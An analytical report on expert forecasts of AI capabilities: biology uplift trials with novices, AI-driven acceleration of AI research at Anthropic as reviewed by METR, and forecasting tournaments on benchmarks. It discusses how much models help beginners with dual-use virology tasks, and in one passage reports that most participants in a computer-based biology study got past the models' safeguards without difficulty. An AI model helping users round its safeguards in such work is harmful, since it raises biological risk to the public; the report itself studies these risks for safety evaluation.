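Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians for the share of participants who would complete all three tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
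|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated both the beginners and AI.

The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated what beginners could do without AI. Perhaps skilled people forget how hard a skill was to learn. The ratio between the virologists' two medians, 1.3, is the closest of the three to the trial's result, and it matches the estimate from Hong and colleagues' statistical model for the three tasks together. Individual virologists may not have expected a ratio of 1.3, since the median for each group of participants may come from a different person. But a developer who compared only the levels would conclude that virologists know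 little about uplift, and the data do not support that.

The trial's organisers also overestimated how many participants would succeed. They planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which made it harder to measure how far off the experts' estimates were.

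### How much one trial can settle

The trial provides strong evidence against the forecasts of the success rate with AI. If the true rate had been 27 percent, as the median forecaster expected, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' estimate of 16 percent, the chance would still have been only about 1 in 280. The trial is weaker evidence against the forecast of 12 percent without AI, since a true rate of 12 percent would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9 percent of the time.

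The trial provides much weaker evidence about the ratio of success with AI to success without it than about the rest of the forecast. The median forecasts imply a ratio of 2.3, which still lies inside the trial's confidence interval. A developer setting a margin by uplift needs this ratio more than any other part of the forecast.

The ranking of the three groups is also uncertain. Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the forecasters' answers, and in more than 75 percent of the samples the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. But none of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant. They scored individual forecasters on 12 questions, all about a single trial, so the questions are related, which is the problem Calleo's correction is meant to handle. The most accurate forecasters'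 estimates of epidemic risk were only slightly lower than everyone else's.

It is unclear how far the result applies outside this laboratory. The work was easier than a real attempt because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might be better at using AI. In the AI group, 40 percent of participants never uploaded an image for the models to examine, although photographs can help diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

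In a commentary published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the trial explains that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it. They may therefore underestimate what AI could do for users who learn to work with it well. The same researcher adds that people in the field don't yet know whether trials over- or underestimate the effect in the real world.

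The participants were also all beginners. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first, so future studies should choose participants who resemble realistic attackers. This is a fair objection to treating the trial as a test of biological risk in general. METR's commentary agrees that studies of experts are essential, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

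### The same generation of models on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as Hong and colleagues' results, found a much larger effect on biology tasks done on a computer. In the study, 57 beginners worked on difficult problems from eight sets of tests, with or without AI, for up to 13 hours on the longest problems. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the laboratory trial.

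Zhang and colleagues report that participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, because its 95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 to 17 percent, a ratio of about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, while experts without AI scored 22 percent.

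The study has weaknesses. Ten participants answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and everyone knew when they were using it. Participants did no better with AI on one of the eight test sets, for which both groups had received the key scientific paper. Still, the effect is too large and consistent to attribute to chance.

AI therefore greatly improved beginners' answers in the computer study but barely changed how often they finished the laboratory work. Laboratory work requires manual skill and practical judgment that text may not convey. Beginners may also fail to recognise bad advice. In the computer study, participants with AI who said they were completely certain averaged only about 45 percent accuracy. Acting on a wrong answer in a laboratory can waste days of work.

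The two studies help explain why the institute's panels erred in opposite directions. The first panel underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, and the second overestimated how much such a model would help people in a laboratory. These errors partly cancel in an overall estimate of risk. A developer who asked only for that estimate might not notice either error, and would seriously underestimate the risk if the obstacles in the laboratory later disappeared.

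Zhang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the panel's estimate that safeguards could bring the risk back to 0.4 percent. Almost 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The panel had been asked to assume much better safeguards than these, along with mandatory screening of DNA orders.

### Why the AI advice failed

A later analysis suggests that lack of manual skill was only part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial with colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI models, concentrating on the DNA task. Before the lab work in this task, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

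In the original analysis, 56 participants in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several possible materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of these succeeded, so the success rate for people with a workable plan may have been as high as 41 percent.

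If all 60 participants who requested any materials had received correct advice and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. But it shows how much of the gap better models could close without teaching anyone manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

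### Revised forecasts and the next trial

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second one, having learned the trial's result and seen one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The estimates also moved much closer together, but people who have seen the same numbers can converge without becoming more accurate.

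The institute also asked how high the risk would be if a repeat of the trial with newer models produced particular results. The median was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the AI group succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if 50 percent did. These figures lie almost on a straight line:

yearly risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02% × (success rate with AI, in percentage points)

On this line, about 0.2 percent of risk would remain even if no beginner succeeded, which makes sense because the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people. Righetti's estimates rise about four times as steeply, but they concern a harder task and assume that AI also helps with planning. A line like this is more useful to a developer than a single risk estimate because the developer can apply it to the result of each new trial. But its slope is still only an opinion, and no trial of beginners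 can test it.

The median forecasts were that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6 and 7.5 percent. In a group of 77, only a result of exactly five successes would fall in that range. The range reflects how closely the forecasters agreed, and the result of a trial would vary much more. If the true rate were exactly 7 percent, a group of 77 would have between two and nine successes about nine times in ten.

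The forecasts for 2026 and 2030 now look low. The forecasters seem to have stayed close to the 5 percent they had just seen, and they made their estimates before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often bad advice had caused failures. However, better advice would not help with every task, and a participant has to succeed at all three.

Active Site has said it wants to repeat the trial, but when Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis in November 2026, they still described trials with more advanced models as future studies. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR's commentary, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The commentary proposes holding such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. Adding another model to a trial costs little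 once the participants are there.

Repeating the trial at the same size could detect a large change. If 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, about 50 people in each group would be enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Distinguishing the forecasters' 7 percent from 5 percent would take about 2,200 in each group. Tracking progress through the smaller steps, as Hong and colleagues did, would give more information with fewer people, but it is less clear what completing half the steps means for the risk of an epidemic.

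## Estimates of how much AI speeds up software and AI research

Active Site's trial measured how much one generation of models could help beginners. A developer setting a margin also has to judge how soon stronger models will arrive, which depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose hacking scores have been rising by one exercise per month. If the latest model solved 52 exercises, its successors would reach the threshold of 60 in eight months. If AI doubled the pace, they would reach it in four months, which may be less than the time between two of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

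The speed-up could also grow. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) points to economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Anthropic therefore treats acceleration as a separate threshold. According to the summary in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) of the wording in force since July 2026, the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when automation is a plausible cause.

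### The 2025 trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks from these projects, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

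METR also asked outside experts to predict the result and paid them according to their accuracy.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter |
| The 16 programmers, before each task | 24% shorter |
| The same programmers, after the study | 20% shorter |
| Trial result | 19% longer |

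The 95 percent confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent. The ratio of task time with AI to task time without it was almost twice what the economists had predicted.

The programmers were reasonably good at forecasting how long tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect, and weeks of experience barely changed their minds. Screen recordings showed them spending less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

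The trial is weak evidence about AI's effect elsewhere, because the programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and they used tools from early 2025. It is stronger evidence about expert judgment, because three groups with different knowledge all made the same mistake. However, METR asked the outside experts for a single number rather than quantiles, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident or had given the middle of a very wide range.

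### Why METR changed the design

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), AI shortened the original programmers' tasks by 18 percent, with a confidence interval from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer. For the new programmers the reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer.

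METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so the most enthusiastic AI users did not take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

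A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if programmers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5 percent of the time on seven of them and 80 percent on the other three. The average saving is 27.5 percent, but if the programmer withholds those three, the trial will find a saving of 5 percent.

The remaining tasks had other problems. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task took. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups from 5 to 25 percent depending on the context. Its overall estimate was 20 percent, using assumptions that deliberately leaned towards high values.

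METR is now considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each person to work entirely with or without AI. It also hopes to learn from records of AI use and from carefully worded surveys, although the 2025 trial showed how badly people can judge their own speed-up. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much AI had changed the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects that they had the 2025 trial in mind. If so, learning about past errors changed their estimates. That is a reason to give experts feedback, though lower answers are not necessarily more accurate.

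### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic has nevertheless relied heavily on its staff to decide whether its models could automate research. In 2025, it asked seven researchers whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher, and none thought it could. Even if the seven had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with up to 35 percent of the company's researchers saying yes.

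In its February 2026 risk report, the company based its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and wording, and because of doubts about the respondents' calibration. METR recommended a larger sample, finer answer options and better wording, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. A question about replacing a junior researcher may therefore miss a speed-up that matters for the safety margin.

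Later figures were about productivity. Anthropic reported that staff estimated a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one straightforward reading of this estimate, that AI is as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The essay considers a gain of that size very unlikely. Employees could also mean that they write four times as much code, which is a much weaker claim.

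The 2025 trial allows a crude correction to the Anthropic staff's estimate of four. Programmers in the trial believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their speed without AI, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing four by 1.5 gives about 2.7. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same factor, and better tools may have changed the size of the error.

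Counting output avoids asking for opinions but raises another problem. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. The following month, METR (2026) estimated what this might mean for researchers as a whole. In its simplest model,

researcher speed-up = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the speed-up is 2.8. Other assumptions about how coding combines with the rest of the work gave values between 2.3 and 2.9. AI help with tasks other than coding would raise the estimate.

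But new code may take more lines than old code to do the same work. In the 2025 trial, programmers wrote 47 percent more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, although they finished more slowly. If half of Anthropic's code were extra lines like these, M would be 4 and the speed-up would fall to 2.

By September, Anthropic was also classifying its research tasks by how much of the work Claude did. Waldvogel (2026), in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work*, reports that Claude led 26 percent of these tasks, up from zero in February, while people supervised and set the general direction. This measure is more specific than a productivity estimate, but Anthropic still judges for itself what counts as leading.

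### A factor just below two

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report had to judge whether the pace of progress had doubled. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

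The public and private versions do not strictly contradict each other, but a reader would draw different conclusions about the margin from each. An estimate with 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles (say 1.5, 1.9 and 2.6, which are invented numbers) would have made clear the chance of having crossed the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its filing to go public that autumn, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks the company has already met it.

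### METR's estimate from inside the company

METR's investigation was much more thorough than a staff survey. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

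METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In the hacking example, a gap that would last eight months at the old pace would last about six months at 1.3 times that pace, four months at twice that pace, and less than three months at three times that pace.

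The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. After October 2025 this score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

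METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, but thought other factors had contributed more in late 2025. One possible cause of the wider trend is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models.

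Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers with full access might still have disagreed.

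### What a doubling would imply

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, quickly revised its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Raising METR's factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, its guess at AI's share, gives about the same result. The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's low figure and 2.4 for its high one.

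Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November below 4 percent. If METR is right, the result exceeded every forecaster's 95th percentile. The forecasters now all expect that AI will probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to a team of the best human researchers, barring a deliberate slowdown. They name METR's report as the biggest single reason, so their new forecasts add little independent support to METR's estimate.

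The experts in METR's 2025 trial greatly overestimated AI's effect, and the AI Futures Project seems to have underestimated it in 2026. A developer could not have corrected both errors by shifting every estimate in the same direction.

Cotra uses METR's estimate to check what staff say about themselves. Progress comes from growing computing power and from better methods, and AI research mainly affects the methods. If f is the share of past progress that came from better methods, and methods now improve s times as fast while computing power grows as before, then

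overall acceleration = (1 − f) + f × s

For overall progress to double, s must be 3 if f is one half, and 2.5 if f is two thirds. Cotra gives 2.5–3 as a rough range for s, then widens it to 2–3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. She assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally, which makes s the square root of the speed-up in labour. Labour must therefore be four to nine times as fast. She raises her estimate to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find as research advances.

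Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12, which is close to this figure, but the agreement depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour counted for two thirds of research instead of half, a labour speed-up of only 5.2 would triple s, instead of 9.

### How staff judgment differs from a structured panel

Structured panels on cyber or biological risk normally include people from several organisations. Anthropic surveyed its own employees, who know the models best but also have the most at stake, and who knew their answers could affect the company. Crossing a threshold can mean costly safeguards or delays, while reports of rapid progress may please investors and recruits, so it is hard to predict which way these interests would bias an answer. Nothing in METR's reviews suggests that employees answered dishonestly.

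Changing the definition of a threshold creates another opportunity for bias. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi observes that the August report replaced simpler threshold definitions with more detailed ones. More detail can make a judgment easier to check, but a company that both defines a threshold and judges whether it has met that threshold could adjust one to suit the other, even unintentionally.

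Colleagues also share tools, projects and office conversation, so their errors are likely to be correlated. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average of 16 answers is only about as reliable as the average of three or four independent ones. Surveying more employees would barely improve this, but adding people from outside the company would help more if they could see the evidence.

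METR's investigators were outsiders, but their estimate also falls short of structured expert judgment. METR attached no probability to its range of 1.3 to 3, so later results can't be used to check whether the range was too narrow. The investigators discussed the same evidence together, and nobody scored them on questions with known answers. The AI Futures Project publishes full probability distributions, which made it possible to detect its November surprise. Its members, too, have taken a public position by calling for a pause in frontier AI development.

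Anthropic has practical reasons to ask its staff for these estimates. Models score near the maximum on its automated tests of research ability, as they do on Cybench. Employees have used unreleased models on real research, which few outsiders have done. They can also answer a survey within days, while a trial takes months and it is now hard to recruit people willing to work without AI. Confidentiality is another obstacle to using an outside panel, though METR's investigation shows that a company can give outsiders access to private data while controlling what they publish.

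The company could still score its staff's estimates. Before testing each new model, it could ask employees and a few outsiders with access for their 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates of the model's score on its capabilities index, and record the answers. It could also have some employees do a sample of tasks without AI, then compare the measured speed-up with what they had estimated. The index forecasts would have to cover several models, so that the seed questions are not too closely related.

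## How well experts have forecast AI capability growth

A developer who asks experts to predict the next model's score can check how accurate similar predictions have been. Since 2022, researchers have asked several groups to forecast what AI systems would achieve by given dates, and many of those dates have passed.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. On AI, it concentrates on four tests: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.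 The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains most of them. If the outcomes always occurred together, the joint probability could be as high as the smallest figure in each column, which is 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. The tournament is therefore closer to evidence of one large forecasting error than of four separate ones.

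Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' lead on AI did not extend to other subjects. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the recent trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that never happened.

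### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, invited people to make forecasts for 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | Value at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
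| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

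The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The median for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, partly because some forecasters expected scores to climb quickly to a ceiling near 90 percent.

Late information helped respondents forecast scores on FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 percent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that this already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

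The error on Cybench is the most relevant to the hacking example. The median forecaster expected scores to rise 27 points, but they rose 47. A developer using this forecast with a threshold at 70 percent would have expected to finish the year eight points below the threshold, but would have finished 12 points above it. Some forecasters had based their forecasts on how hard the exercises looked and ignored the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, a mistake that a developer forecasting its own private results would not make.

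The AI Digest also asked about capability thresholds directly. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated the danger of its models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help. The forecasters did better on cybersecurity and model autonomy. They gave chances of 60 and 65 percent that these ratings would rise from low to medium, and both did. The ratings depend on the company's judgment as well as its models' capabilities, and Active Site's trial found little benefit to beginners in the laboratory.

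Forecasters underestimated revenue more, in relative terms, than any other measure. The organisers had given them an outdated starting figure, based partly on data from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling that, the highest growth many forecasters assumed, would have given only $19 billion.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

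| Question | When asked | Value at the start | Median expert forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Summer 2025 | 19% | 31% | 41% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Summer 2025 | 19% | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | 19% | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | November–December 2025 | about 7% | 14% | At least 33% |
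| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The 94 percent figure comes from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That figure exceeded the median expert's forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

The experts also gave 25th and 75th percentiles for FrontierMath. Their median 75th percentile for the end of 2025 was 41.3 percent, just above the actual score, so the result was only mildly surprising. Their median 75th percentiles for the end of 2027 and the end of 2030 were 70 and 93 percent, and the score had passed both by September 2026. A well-calibrated expert should see a result above the 75th percentile one time in four, so this single case does not prove overconfidence. A developer setting a safety margin would need a 95th percentile, which LEAP did not ask for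 on this question.

LiveCodeBench Pro consists of programming contest problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. A reader commented on the post that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had each solved one. Each solved problem adds almost seven points. Todd gives a higher figure of 53 percent by the end of 2025.

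An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates time horizons from software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts expected the longest horizon at 80 percent success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its estimates, with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

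The outdated starting point explains much of this error. The forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December implies doubling about every seven months. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, however, the same forecast allows only 10 percent growth in almost eight months. Todd predicted six hours, which implies doubling every four months from the old figure, and in October he considered that forecast on track. A developer could avoid this mistake by testing its newest model before surveying the experts, or by asking them about growth from a score they have not yet seen.

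### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10 percent chance by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave about 30 percent or less and a quarter gave about 81 percent or more.

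AI solved two of the problems within 15 months. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof contains 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

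Given what AI has done, the forecast of 10 percent by 2027 was much too low, but LEAP's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". The white paper by Murphy and colleagues requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from it, found the solution. Help counts as substantial only if a majority of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Clay Institute also waits at least two years after a solution is published in a qualifying outlet, so a solution from autumn 2026 cannot meet that requirement before autumn 2028.

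Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, who also co-wrote the white paper, noticed the rule and gave only 2 percent for 2027 but 40 percent for 2030, twice the median. These forecasts show how an expert can separate the formal question from AI's ability. The median of 10 percent for 2027 is hard to explain if most experts had read the rule and taken it seriously. Many were probably estimating when AI would find a solution.

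This would distort the weights in Cooke's method if an analyst used the question as a seed. An expert who gave 1 percent because they thought AI could never do such mathematics would score as well as one who gave 1 percent because of the waiting period. The analyst would then give both more weight on questions about AI's abilities than an expert who had correctly expected rapid progress.

A record of past solutions would not have helped. One solution in 25 years, treated as a constant rate, implies a 9 percent chance of another by the end of 2027, 19 percent by 2030 and 46 percent by 2040. The first two figures are very close to the experts' medians, perhaps by coincidence. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were even further off, with more than 1,000 of them giving a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind, according to Todd.

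### A misreported question

LEAP also described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can surpass the best human minds and workers. LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to the world. For the rapid scenario, the average expert answered 23 percent. The original white paper instead described this figure as the chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

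As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explains, the two questions can have very different answers. Suppose an expert sees a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The expert thinks 90 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 percent will choose it even if it doesn't. The share to expect is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

In the other direction, an expert who has the same view of the panel and answers 23 percent would see only about a 4 percent chance of rapid progress. A developer would treat a 4 percent risk very differently from a 23 percent risk.

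Nobody knows which question the respondents thought they were answering. The scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected the wording after titotal raised the problem. Its researchers defended asking about the panel because they can score the answer in 2030, while people may still disagree about which scenario came true. They also said the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which titotal accepted as a fair point. It seems better to ask experts for both their own probabilities and their predictions about the panel, as titotal would.

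### Whether the errors run in one direction

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd derived this rough rule after seeing the outcomes, so it needs to be tested on new predictions.

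Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too low, though one miss may be smaller than it looks. Todd lists a forecast of 32 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but LEAP's original question covered the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. If the forecast was for the end of 2025, it was too low by about nine points rather than by more than 60.

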